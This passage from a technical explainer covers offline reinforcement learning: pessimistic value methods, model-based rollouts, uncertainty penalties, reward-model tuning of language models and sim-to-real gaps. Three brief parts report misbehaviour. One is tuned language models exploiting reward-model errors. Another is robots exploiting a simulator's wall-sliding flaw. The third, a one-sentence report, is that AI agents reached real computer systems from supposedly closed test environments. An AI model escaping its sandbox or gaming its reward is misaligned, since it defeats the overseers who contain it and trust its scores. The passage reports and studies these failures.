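α · ( E[ ln Σ_a exp Q(s,a) ] − E[ Q(s,a) ] ) + ½ · E[ (Q(s,a) − target)² ]

where the averages are over the log. The first term is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, so minimizing it pushes down whichever values are highest. The second term pushes the values of recorded actions back up. For a table and a single decision, the minimum satisfies

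Q(a) = average reward of a − α · ( p(a) / share of a in the log − 1 )

where p(a) is exp Q(a) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all actions. With α = 0.1, the values for the dosing log are 0.74 for A, 0.46 for B and −1.06 for C. Dose D has no records to hold its value up, so it falls without limit. With α = 0.01 the program chooses B by a narrow margin, and with α = 0.001 it chooses C.

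Dose A's value is above its recorded average of 0.70, which is consistent with the theory because Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the policy's expected value, not on the value of each action. For simplicity, they assume that every action has some records in every logged state. The penalty also depends on each action's share of the records, not the number of records. If the log were a thousand times larger with the same proportions, C would have 4,000 recoveries in 4,000 patients and still have a value of −1.06, unless people reduced α. The theory allows this, since the α needed for the guarantee shrinks as the data grow.

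*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a separate function V(s) to stand in for the maximum. The program fits three things to the log:

V: minimize E[ w · (Q(s,a) − V(s))² ], with w = τ if Q(s,a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below

Q: minimize E[ (r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s,a))² ]

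π: maximize E[ exp(β · (Q(s,a) − V(s))) · ln π(a|s) ]

With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average over recorded actions. A higher τ gives more weight to the better actions, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. Q is trained with ordinary squared error because it should average over chance outcomes. If the uneven weights applied to individual outcomes, one patient's lucky recovery would make the treatment look good.

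For the dosing log, V is 0.706 at τ = 0.5, 0.730 at 0.9, 0.789 at 0.99 and 0.941 at 0.999. At the highest settings, V approaches dose C's average of 1.00, so IQL removes the danger from doses with no records but not from doses with only a few.

*Imitation*, or behavioural cloning, maximizes E[ln π(a|s)] over the log. It estimates no values, so it cannot overestimate them, but it is not designed to improve on the clinicians. A variant called return-conditioned supervised learning (RvS) adds the total reward that followed each action as an input to the network, then sets that input high when choosing actions. On the ward, this means copying the treatment of the 709 patients who recovered, of whom 88.9 per cent received A, 10.6 per cent B and 0.6 per cent C. The expected recovery rate rises only from 0.706 to 0.707, because when results depend heavily on chance, the successes in the log are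 mostly lucky cases.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ, κ = 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IQL, β = 10 | 78.6% | 14.4% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Imitation | 89.6% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 0% |

### What caution costs when the log is good

Rawat compared these methods in a simulated shop, where the best policy can be computed exactly. Each season, the shop has 20 periods to sell 30 units of perishable stock at prices from 1 to 10 dollars. Demand moves at random among four levels, and each unit left unsold at the end costs 2 dollars. The logging policy has a sensible target price for each level of demand. It usually picks a price within two dollars of the target, but 15 per cent of the time it picks any price at random. Each method learned from 500 recorded seasons, and Rawat repeated the experiment 20 times.

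He then varied the proportion of purely random prices in the log. The Decision Transformer in this table works like RvS but uses a larger network that reads the preceding steps as a sequence.

| Method | Main experiment, share of the best possible return | 5% and 30% random prices | 90% random prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| RvS | 97.0% | close to imitation | 86% |
| Imitation | 96.8% | 95–97% | 95–97% |
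| Decision Transformer | 96.3% | close to imitation | 86% |
| CQL | 92.6% | about 92% | about 92% |
| BCQ | 92.0% | about 92% | 25.6% |
| IQL | 91.8% | about 92% | about 92% |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 24.7% | 17–27% | 17–27% |

Fitted Q-iteration loses three quarters of the attainable return, and the cautious methods recover most of that loss. But simply imitating the logging policy earns more, at about 186 dollars a season against 178 for CQL and 177 for IQL. The logging policy was already close to the best one, so estimating values could add little, and the remaining errors in those estimates made the cautious methods depart from good prices. A hospital whose clinicians already treat patients well could likewise get worse results by replacing their habits with a cautious learned policy.

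Surprisingly, fitted Q-iteration does no better when prices are almost uniformly random, even though the log then contains every price. The size of the problem may explain this. The 2,480 combinations of stock, demand and time make 24,800 state-action pairs, but the log has only 10,000 records, so most pairs have no record under any logging policy. Rawat also ran fitted Q-iteration without a common stabilizer, a slowly changing copy of the network that computes the targets, which CQL and IQL both had. He left it out on purpose to show the failure clearly, but this means some of the gap between 24.7 and 92 per cent comes from the missing stabilizer and not from the lack of pessimism.

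When 90 per cent of prices are random, BCQ fails because every price passes its filter. The logging policy's favourite price then has roughly a 12 per cent chance of being chosen and every other price about 9 per cent, all above the filter's threshold. Imitation still does well because the favourite remains the most common price. The experiment therefore tests a logging policy that is noisier, not one whose favourite prices are bad. In an earlier version, the logging policy chose 10 dollars 85 per cent of the time, regardless of demand. Imitation, BCQ, RvS and the Decision Transformer all learned to always charge 10 dollars, and earned 169 dollars.

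Two other details limit what we can conclude from the ranking. Rawat's version of IQL chooses the price with the highest Q̂ among all ten at the end, whereas the original IQL copies recorded actions with weights. His version can therefore pick a price with no record, and the original might have scored differently. CQL needed a search over four values of α, and the larger ones made it repeat the logged action in most states. When Rawat raised the cost of unsold stock to 10 dollars a unit, every method fell to about half of the best possible return.

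Pessimism can also rule out the right action. In another of Rawat's examples, an engine's owner decides whether to keep or replace it. The log has 40 records of each choice at low mileage and 40 of keeping the engine at high mileage, but none of replacing it at high mileage, which is the best choice there.

| At high mileage | True value | Fitted Q-iteration | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4.079 | 1.999 | 2.000 |
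| Replace (no records) | 4.310 | 0.000 | −2.779 |

Both methods keep the old engine. Fitted Q-iteration starts from a default of 0, which is below the true value in this case, so it underestimates the value. CQL lowers the estimate further, making it less accurate. Its penalty lowers the values of good and bad untried actions alike, because the log contains nothing that distinguishes them.

### States that the log lacks

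The repairs so far concern unfamiliar actions in familiar states. Kumar and colleagues point out that training never uses values from unfamiliar states, because every s′ in a target comes from the log. CQL's penalty also applies only in logged states. Once deployed, however, the policy can reach states outside the log, where its choices are pure extrapolation. If it has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the logged states at each step, it has a 63 per cent chance of leaving them within 100 steps.

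Restricting a policy to recorded actions does not always prevent overestimated values. Suppose a supervisor stops a robot whenever it gets near a staircase. The log contains the step towards the stairs, so a policy that imitates the log may take it, but the log has no record of what to do next. BCQ addresses this partly by training two value networks and giving more weight to the lower estimate. The two estimates tend to differ for unfamiliar states, so actions that lead to those states score lower.

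Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that this effect can be strong enough to make up for a wrong reward. They replaced the rewards in standard test logs with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. For the Hopper, an algorithm called ATAC often still learned to move forward without falling. It did better than the logging policy and imitation, and sometimes better than it did when trained with the true rewards.

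They explain this by proving that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximizing the total of whatever rewards the log gives while staying within the recorded state-action pairs. If nearly every way of staying there is good, the rewards hardly matter. The proof also bounds the chance of ever leaving the recorded states, which a filter on individual actions does not do.

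If the Hopper's rewards are reversed so that each upright step scores, say, −1, staying upright forever has a value of −100 at a discount factor of 0.99. A learner will choose this over falling only if it assigns the unrecorded states after a fall a value below −100. A log that marked each fall as the end of the task would make falling look better, because no more penalties would follow. Li and colleagues removed these markers when they trained with wrong rewards, so their data didn't show what follows a fall.

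The result depends on how people collected the data. Li and colleagues describe several kinds of log in which staying close to the records leads to good behaviour:

- An expert produced the log, so the only way to stay within it is to act like the expert.
- The recording stopped when something went wrong, so the longer trajectories are the better ones.
- The task has a goal where the robot can stay indefinitely, and failed attempts run out of time.

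The experiments covered about 16,000 policies trained with five algorithms, and the effect disappeared where these biases were absent. In the logs of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, every trajectory has 1,000 steps, so length does not indicate quality. With wrong rewards, the algorithms mostly did no better than imitation on these logs. They also did worse with wrong rewards than with true ones on logs that mixed many policies, because such logs contain many ways to survive, some of them poor. More varied data, which helps a learner with the right reward, can therefore hurt one with the wrong reward. The algorithm matters too, since CQL failed almost completely with wrong rewards on every log from a simulated walking robot.

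Hospital records probably lack the useful bias in length. Both death and recovery end a stay in intensive care, so a learner that favoured long records could favour long stays. Li and colleagues warn that a log can also be biased against what people want, in which case a pessimistic learner may behave badly even with the correct reward.

One direct use of this effect is to delete every transition that had a safety cost and train on what remains. On a set of safety tasks, two ordinary pessimistic algorithms trained this way performed comparably to the best specialized method for each task, except in tasks where a robot has to move in a circle, which were also hard for other methods. The deletion works only if someone has labelled the unsafe transitions correctly.

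### Answers that nobody compared

Developers of language models have a similar problem when they tune a model to people's preferences. They show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers. They then fit a reward model r̂ so that the probability of preferring answer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. In the standard method, which Rawat sets out, they tune the language model π to maximize

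E[ r̂(s,y) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here s is the prompt, and π_ref is the model before this tuning. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an answer. It grows as π moves away from π_ref.

The reward model has to extrapolate for answers unlike any that the raters compared, and tuning searches for the answers it scores highest. Generating new answers during tuning does not correct the reward model's errors, because the frozen model, not a person, scores them. The errors do not compound as they do in fitted Q-iteration, but there are so many possible answers that the search can find rare, large errors.

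The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|s) · exp(r̂(s,y)/λ). Suppose π_ref produces a bad answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 5 points above all the others. The tuned model then gives that answer 1.2 per cent of the time with λ = 2, 13 per cent with λ = 1, and 96 per cent with λ = 0.5. The penalty thus works like a soft version of BCQ's filter, and an answer that π_ref never gives keeps a probability of zero.

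However, the penalty measures distance from π_ref, not from the comparison data. The two distances are similar if developers collect comparisons on answers from π_ref, as the standard method does. If the compared answers came from other models, the tuned model could stay near π_ref and still give kinds of answers that no rater has seen.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimizes

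−ln σ( λ · ln[ π(y_w|s) / π_ref(y_w|s) ] − λ · ln[ π(y_l|s) / π_ref(y_l|s) ] )

The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Suppose π_ref gives each of the two answers 10 per cent of the time. If tuning lowers the preferred answer to 5 per cent and the rejected one to 0.5 per cent, the loss with λ = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.10, although both answers have become rarer. The other 14.5 percentage points have moved to answers outside the comparison, and this pair provides no information about whether those answers are good.

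*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests another way to limit reliance on a learned reward. The method fits several reward and value functions to preference data and uses a smaller discount factor wherever the value estimates disagree most. In the example with ten missing actions, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 cut the overestimate from 99 to 9. The paper assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. With negative rewards, a smaller discount factor would raise the estimates. The method learned some robotic manipulation tasks well from only ten comparisons. The experiments covered control and navigation tasks, not language models.

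Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse how much preference data a pessimistic learner needs. For tasks of H steps and n labelled trajectories, the loss compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

H² · √( C / n )

where C is the best policy's concentrability coefficient. Comparisons give the same dependence on H, C and n as a numerical score for each whole trajectory. Compared with rewards at every step, a single score per trajectory adds one factor of H to the error, and Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can avoid this. If a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the data needed can grow as 2^H even with good coverage.

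These theorems concern general decision problems, but they suggest why coverage is so difficult with text. A language model's state includes every word so far, so the probability ratios between policies multiply, as they did for the robot making ten correct moves. If the best policy makes each word of a 200-word answer 10 per cent more likely than the logging policy does, the coefficient is at least 1.1^200, or about 190 million. Ren and Xie note that a measure like the Bellman-error shift coefficient could replace C. Records of similar answers would then count towards coverage, to the extent that the reward model captures similarity correctly.

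## Learned models and what their uncertainty misses

SPIBB counts how often each action led from one state to another, and the resulting frequencies form a simple model of the environment. Jiang and Xie use the term certainty equivalence for computing a policy's value in such a model as if the model were exact. When measurements are continuous, engineers replace the table of frequencies with a neural network, trained on the log to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. A learner can then start from a recorded patient, choose a dose that no clinician gave in that state, and use the network's prediction for the next hour. A chain of such predictions is called a *rollout*.

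Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, point out that every record helps to train a model, even when rewards are rare, and that the training targets are recorded states, not the program's own estimates. They took two algorithms designed for live learning and ran them unmodified on logs from simulated robots. On a log of everything the Hopper robot did while an earlier program was learning, MBPO, which uses rollouts in a model, scored 49.8, and SAC, which learned values from the records alone, scored 1.9. Random behaviour scores about 0 on this scale and an expert about 100. But the log contains nothing to correct a prediction about an action that nobody took, so the learner also needs an estimate of how reliable the model is.

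### Randomness in the world and model uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the result depends on chance or because the model has too little data. The dosing log shows how different these are:

| Dose | Average | Spread of single results (standard deviation) | Uncertainty about the average (Hoeffding half-width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.136 |
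| C | 1.00 | 0 | 0.68 |
| D | undefined | undefined | infinite |

The spread measures randomness in the world. Even after a million patients on dose A, nobody could predict whether the next one would recover. The half-width measures model uncertainty, which shrinks as records accumulate. The recorded doses rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Dose C has no spread because all four of its patients recovered, so a program that penalized only the spread would choose C, however large the penalty.

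### How a one-step error grows

Suppose the model gives the right rewards, all between 0 and 1, but slightly wrong probabilities for the next state. Let ε be the largest L1 error, which is the sum over all next states of |P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)|. The *simulation lemma*, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh, limits the resulting error in the value of any policy:

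|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ γ·ε / ( 2·(1 − γ)² )

An L1 error of 0.01 means that the model puts half a per cent of the probability on the wrong next states. A wrong next state can change the value by at most 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible value. Each step therefore adds at most γ · 0.005/(1 − γ) to the error, and adding up the discounted steps multiplies this by another 1/(1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.95, the bound on the value error is 1.9 out of a possible 20. At 0.99, it is 49.5 out of 100. A reward error of 0.01 has a much smaller effect, adding at most 0.01/(1 − γ), or 1 when γ is 0.99.

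This argument counts some of the same probability more than once. If half a per cent goes astray at every step, the total after 201 steps exceeds 100 per cent, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the probability that the model and the real environment still share. At least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of it survives each step, which gives

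|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/( 1 − γ·(1 − ε/2) )

The bound falls to about 1.7 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 33 at 0.99. It can't be improved without further assumptions, because it is reached exactly in the following example. A patient stays stable forever, with a reward of 1 every hour, but the model predicts a 0.005 chance each hour of moving permanently to a state with no reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's estimate is 67, a difference of 33.

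An L1 error of 0.01 is also hard to achieve. With two possible results, it requires knowing the recovery probability to within 0.005, which would take about 74,000 patients by Hoeffding's inequality. With dose A's 900 records, the L1 error could be as large as 0.09. If every step of a long treatment had an error of that size, the original bound at 0.99 would be 446, more than four times the largest possible value, and the tight bound would be 82. Lobel and Parr note that the policy that is best in the model can fall short of the truly best policy by twice the bound.

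Both bounds need a limit on the model's error in every state, but a log can only show the average error where it has records. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* therefore gives another bound that adds the model's average error on the logged data to the difference between the target policy and the logging policy. The model-error term still grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness result that progress requires changing what the model learns to predict well rather than sharpening the analysis.

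### A penalty or a cut-off

Two methods from 2020 use an ensemble to estimate where a model may be wrong. The ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same log, usually from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the log has many records and may disagree elsewhere.

MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the reward at each imagined step.

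1. Train several networks on the log. Each predicts an average and a standard deviation for the next state and the reward.
2. Start from recorded states and run short rollouts under the current policy.
3. Replace each predicted reward r̂(s,a) with r̂(s,a) − λ·u(s,a), where u is the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts.
4. Train the policy and its value estimate on a mixture of imagined and recorded steps, then return to step 2.

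The output is the policy at the end of training. If u(s,a) were never smaller than the model's true error, and λ were large enough, a policy's penalized value in the model would be a lower bound on its real value. The policy that MOPO returns would then satisfy, for every policy π,

ρ(π_new) ≥ ρ(π) − 2λ · (total discounted u along π's path in the model)

This resembles the guarantee for pessimistic value iteration, but it requires a very large λ. For rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, λ is 99, so an L1 error of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.99, which cancels almost all of the maximum reward. Yu and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune and acknowledge that their u has no guarantee.

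The original u is meant to include both the world's randomness and model uncertainty, and five networks that all predict the same wide spread incur a large penalty even though they agree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead describes penalties of this kind as measuring disagreement between the networks, which leaves out the world's randomness.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses disagreement between learned models. It trains four networks to predict the next state and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the state-action pair counts as unknown, and taking that action in the model leads to an artificial state called HALT. The program can't leave HALT and receives a reward of −κ there at every step. A planning algorithm then improves a policy in this modified model. With κ = 1 and a discount factor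 of 0.99, HALT has a value of −100, so a policy does better by avoiding unknown pairs unless its other options are equally bad.

As the log grows, the sampling errors vanish, and the possible loss compared with the best policy falls to

( 2·R_max / (1 − γ) ) · E[γ^T]

where T is the number of steps before the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 73 if T is always 100, and 1.3 if it is 500. More records of familiar actions don't reduce this loss. Yu and colleagues see an advantage for their penalty here, because a policy can take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states, whereas MOReL ends the rollout at the first one.

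MOReL's average score was 64.4 in tests on 12 logs of simulated robots, compared with 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for conservative Q-learning. When Kidambi and colleagues planned in a learned model without the cut-off, the policies improved at first, but several quickly got worse after a few hundred rounds. This suggests that the planner had begun to exploit the model's errors. With the cut-off, the value in the model never rose far above the real value.

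MOPO did well on tasks that require behaviour outside the log. Yu and colleagues took records of a simulated robot learning to run and changed the rewards so that it also had to jump. MOPO scored 4,017, or 2,971 without its penalty. The best recorded attempt scored 1,809, and the best method without a model scored 1,070. But on a Hopper log that included expert runs, MOPO scored only 23.7, while simple imitation scored 111.9. In theory, well-calibrated uncertainty and the right λ should lead only to safe improvements, but in practice MOPO often fails to match an expert whose behaviour is in the log. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) makes the same criticism.

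### Networks that agree and are wrong

An uncertainty estimate is *calibrated* if errors are as large and as frequent as it predicts. Disagreement between networks is not automatically calibrated, because the networks share their data and most of their assumptions.

Networks trained on the same data can agree without good evidence, as they do on dose C. If they are flexible enough to fit each dose separately, they all learn a recovery rate of 1.00 from the same four patients. Training each network on a different random sample of the log hardly helps, because all four patients recovered. MOReL would classify C as known and MOPO would find almost no spread to penalize, so the visit count of 4 is a better warning than either method's uncertainty estimate.

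At dose D, a shared assumption can make the networks wrong in the same direction. Suppose every network can only fit a straight line, like the earlier model of dose and recovery. If they were trained on different samples of the log, their predictions for D would average about 0.89, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. If toxicity lowers the true rate to 0.20, nearly all the predictions are far too high. Ten times as many records of A, B and C would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.04, and the networks would agree more closely on the same wrong answer. Real networks can fit curves, but beyond the recorded doses their predictions still depend on how engineers built and trained them.

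Recent evidence on ensembles is mixed. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained an ensemble on a log that contained only one of two possible actions. The networks disagreed roughly ten times as much on the missing action as on the recorded one, so the ensemble detected the gap in this case. In their robot experiments, the average score on the standard 12 logs was 80.1 with 100 networks, 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with five. On a set of tasks with a robotic hand, however, five networks did slightly better than 20. MOReL used only four networks, though for a different purpose, so these scores do not directly apply to it. They are also only indirect evidence about calibration. Measuring calibration would require comparing the predicted errors with the actual ones, especially for actions outside the log.

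### Perfect models that made learning fail

If model errors were the only problem, a perfect model would be ideal. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator that had produced the logs. They kept the rest of the procedure, including rollouts of only a few steps. With no model error and no uncertainty, the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and a later method called MOBILE all become zero, so one experiment stands for all three. (Kidambi and colleagues used a different planning algorithm for MOReL, which this experiment did not test.)

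The table also gives results for RAVL, the team's proposed fix. The "mixed" logs come from programs that were still learning, and the "medium" logs come from a partly trained policy. The "medium-expert" logs also include records from an expert.

| Robot and log | MOBILE, learned model | Uncertainty penalties, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
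| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

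With the true dynamics, the score fell by more than 80 per cent on five of the nine logs and by 22 and 31 per cent on two others. It hardly changed on the remaining two.

The cause is the length of the rollouts. Engineers keep them short because prediction errors accumulate, but the learner then needs a value for the state where each rollout stops. For example, suppose a robot's log covers places 0 to 10 in a numbered corridor. The robot moves at most one place per step, and each rollout starts from a logged place and lasts five steps. A rollout can reach place 15 only if it starts at place 10, and only on its last step. The imagined data therefore contain moves into place 15 but none out of it. The learner uses the value of place 15 to compute the target for place 14, but no update corrects the value of place 15. Sims and colleagues call such a state *edge-of-reach*, meaning that some policy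 can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it sooner.

If the value of place 15 is 1 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, the value of place 14 becomes 0.99 too high and that of place 10 becomes 0.95 too high. A neural network tends to raise the value of place 15 along with them, so the error grows, as it did for unrecorded actions in fitted Q-iteration. A model lets the learner try any action in the middle of a rollout, but the same problem occurs at the states where the rollout ends.

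Sims and colleagues found value estimates above ten billion for the Walker2d robot. Estimates that high would require rewards of around 100 million per step, but the learned model predicted about 4 per step, the same as the true simulator. Errors in the model's predicted rewards therefore can't explain the estimates.

They also reproduced the failure in a simple two-dimensional world, where the policy moves a point and the point's position determines the reward. Rollouts stopped after 10 steps, while real attempts lasted 30. The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began to head for places it had never reached. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and it ended up ignoring the rewards completely. When the team inserted the correct values at those states, which made up only 0.4 per cent of the states used in training, the policy learned the task.

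RAVL can't rely on correct values, so it trains at least ten value networks and uses the lowest estimate at the next state:

target = r + γ · min_i Q̂_i(s′, π(s′))

The networks differ most at states whose values no update has corrected, so their minimum is low there. An extra term in the training objective keeps the networks from becoming too similar. On the nine logs in the table, RAVL averaged 93.8 with a learned model and 96.0 with the true dynamics. With learned models on all 12 standard logs, it averaged 77.3, slightly below MOBILE's 80.0. The team retuned the strength of the extra term for the true dynamics, where no setting of the older penalties could help.

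Sims and colleagues argue that the older penalties worked because they happened to suppress the edge-of-reach states. The states that short rollouts barely reach also tend to be far from the log, where model uncertainty is high. On three logs, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27. These correlations support the argument but are small enough to leave room for other explanations. The models for these benchmarks are also unusually accurate, and the team expects model errors to be important elsewhere. When learning from camera images, they kept an uncertainty penalty alongside RAVL because it improved the results.

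In hospital data, patients' responses vary by chance, so MOPO's penalty would not disappear even with a perfect model. It would still apply to treatments with variable results, even if their average result was well known.

### Longer rollouts instead of penalties

Longer rollouts are another way to reduce the effect of errors in the final value estimate. After H imagined steps, that error is multiplied by γ^H, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, 95 per cent of the error remains after five steps and 0.7 per cent after 500. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) also warns that errors in the value estimates accumulate when rollouts are too short, though rollouts that are too long accumulate errors in the model.

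Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, a method that uses long rollouts and no penalty. It draws one of its 100 networks for each rollout and stops the rollout when the networks disagree more than they do on any record in the log. Rollouts typically last 64 to 512 steps. When the team lowered the limit to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the log, rollouts became much shorter, value estimates rose far above the actual results, and the average score on the 12 standard logs fell from 80.1 to 22.5. This agrees with the explanation by Sims and colleagues, who had found the same kind of collapse with short rollouts and perfect models.

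NEUBAY's average was still below the best penalized method's 83.6. It did worse on logs with narrow coverage, and on a set of maze tasks it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best other model-based method. A moderate penalty made little difference on average but helped a lot on some logs, raising one Hopper score from 54 to 106. As is common in this research, the team chose two settings for each log by testing the finished policies in the real simulator, which a hospital with only a log can't do.

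The method also calls for caution because it is meant to train a policy that remembers what has happened so far and can test an unfamiliar action after deployment. In the example with two actions, the policy briefly tries the missing one and keeps using it if the results are good. Such a test does little harm when a bad result means only a lost reward, but on a hospital ward it could mean giving patients dose D to find out whether it works.

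### Which errors an uncertainty penalty catches

A penalty based on disagreement works when the networks extrapolate in different directions, as they did for the missing action in the test by Ni and colleagues. It can't detect an error that all the networks share. In the earlier example of hidden confounding, every network would learn that the helpful drug does harm, and a larger log would only make their predictions agree more closely. If a data centre replaces its pumps after the log ends, the networks can still agree, because they all learned how the old pumps behaved.

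| Source of error | Response of a disagreement penalty | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar action on which the networks differ | Large | The penalty itself |
| A few lucky results, as with dose C | Small if every network fits them | Visit counts |
| A wrong assumption that all the networks share | Small | Knowledge of the drug or machine, or new records |
| A relevant factor missing from the log | Small | People who know how clinicians chose |
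| Equipment or practice that has changed | Small if the old records were plentiful | Recent measurements |
| Values at edge-of-reach states | Large only if the model is also uncertain there | Disagreement between value networks |

A model can pass a test on held-back records and still be wrong about dose D or the new pumps, because those records have the same gaps as the rest of the log.

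## Simulators and the trials they can replace

Engineers can also build a simulator from knowledge that no log contains, such as the laws of motion or the rate at which a drug leaves the blood. A program can then give dose D to a million simulated patients without harming anyone. It can try every action as often as computing time allows, so the main concern becomes the simulator's accuracy rather than coverage. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million simulated patients are enough to estimate D's simulated recovery rate to within 0.14 percentage points with 95% confidence. But if the simulator leaves out the drug's toxicity, the estimate will be wrong for real patients, and simulating more patients won't correct it.

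A simulated trial is harmless only if its effects stay inside the simulator. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that AI agents had reached real computer systems from test environments people had thought were closed (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) point out in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that robotics and driving rarely have a perfect simulator, because the physics is complex and task-specific data are scarce. Engineers usually check a simulator against records of normal operation, so they test it least in dangerous states.

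Suppose engineers check a driving simulator against a year of records of ordinary braking, in which no car braked harder than 3 m/s². In the simulator, full braking gives 9 m/s², and a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) stops in 22 metres. On a wet road the tyres allow only 4 m/s², and the car needs 50 metres. The simulator still matches every record, because gentle braking never reaches the limit of the tyres' grip. A program trained in the simulator and rewarded for short journeys would learn to brake 22 metres before an obstacle, and on the wet road it would hit the obstacle at about 54 km/h.

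### Robots that slid along walls

A program that maximizes its score in a simulator will also find the simulator's errors that raise the score. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, documented a case in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. They trained nine programs, each for 500 million simulated steps, to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point. They then scanned a real room containing cardboard obstacles and tested the programs on the same routes in the room and in its digital copy. Each program made 45 real runs and 45 simulated ones. The real runs took 40.5 hours in total.

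In the simulator, all but one of the programs reached the goal nearly every time, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. One cause was that Habitat let the simulated robot slide along a wall after hitting it, whereas the real robot stops on contact. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, so a slide around a corner counted as a shortcut through the wall. The programs had learned to take these shortcuts.

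Without any new real runs, the team tried 22 settings of the simulator, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting, without sliding or movement error, raised the correlation to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of program pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose and evaluated the setting on the same nine programs in the same room. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a different error.

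The three programs that Kadian and colleagues trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the path score in the real room, compared with 0.77 in the simulator with sliding on. The six trained without it averaged 0.55 in the real room, although those six also differed in their training noise. These results are milder than the paper's claim that policies which rely on sliding fail disastrously on a real robot. In this experiment, the error affected the comparison between programs more than it hurt their average performance.

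### Fitting, varying and correcting a simulator

*System identification* chooses the simulator's unknown settings θ, such as masses, friction and delays, so that its predictions match real records:

θ̂ = argmin_θ Σ_i ‖ s′_i − f_θ(s_i,a_i) ‖²

Here f_θ(s,a) is the next state that the simulator predicts. The method assumes that the simulator's equations have the right form and that the records depend on every setting. The braking log shows how the car responds to light pressure on the pedal, but any grip limit above 3 m/s² fits the log equally well, so the method could return 4 m/s² or 9 m/s².

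Matching a simulation to the real test conditions can matter as much as getting its physics right. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared simulated and real results on four robot tasks. The correlation was −0.475 with a standard simulated benchmark, so methods that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robots. It was 0.895 with simulations built to mirror the real set-ups.

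*Domain randomisation* needs no real records. Engineers choose a range for each setting, and the program trains in many versions of the simulator with settings drawn at random from those ranges:

max_π E_θ[ ρ_θ(π) ]

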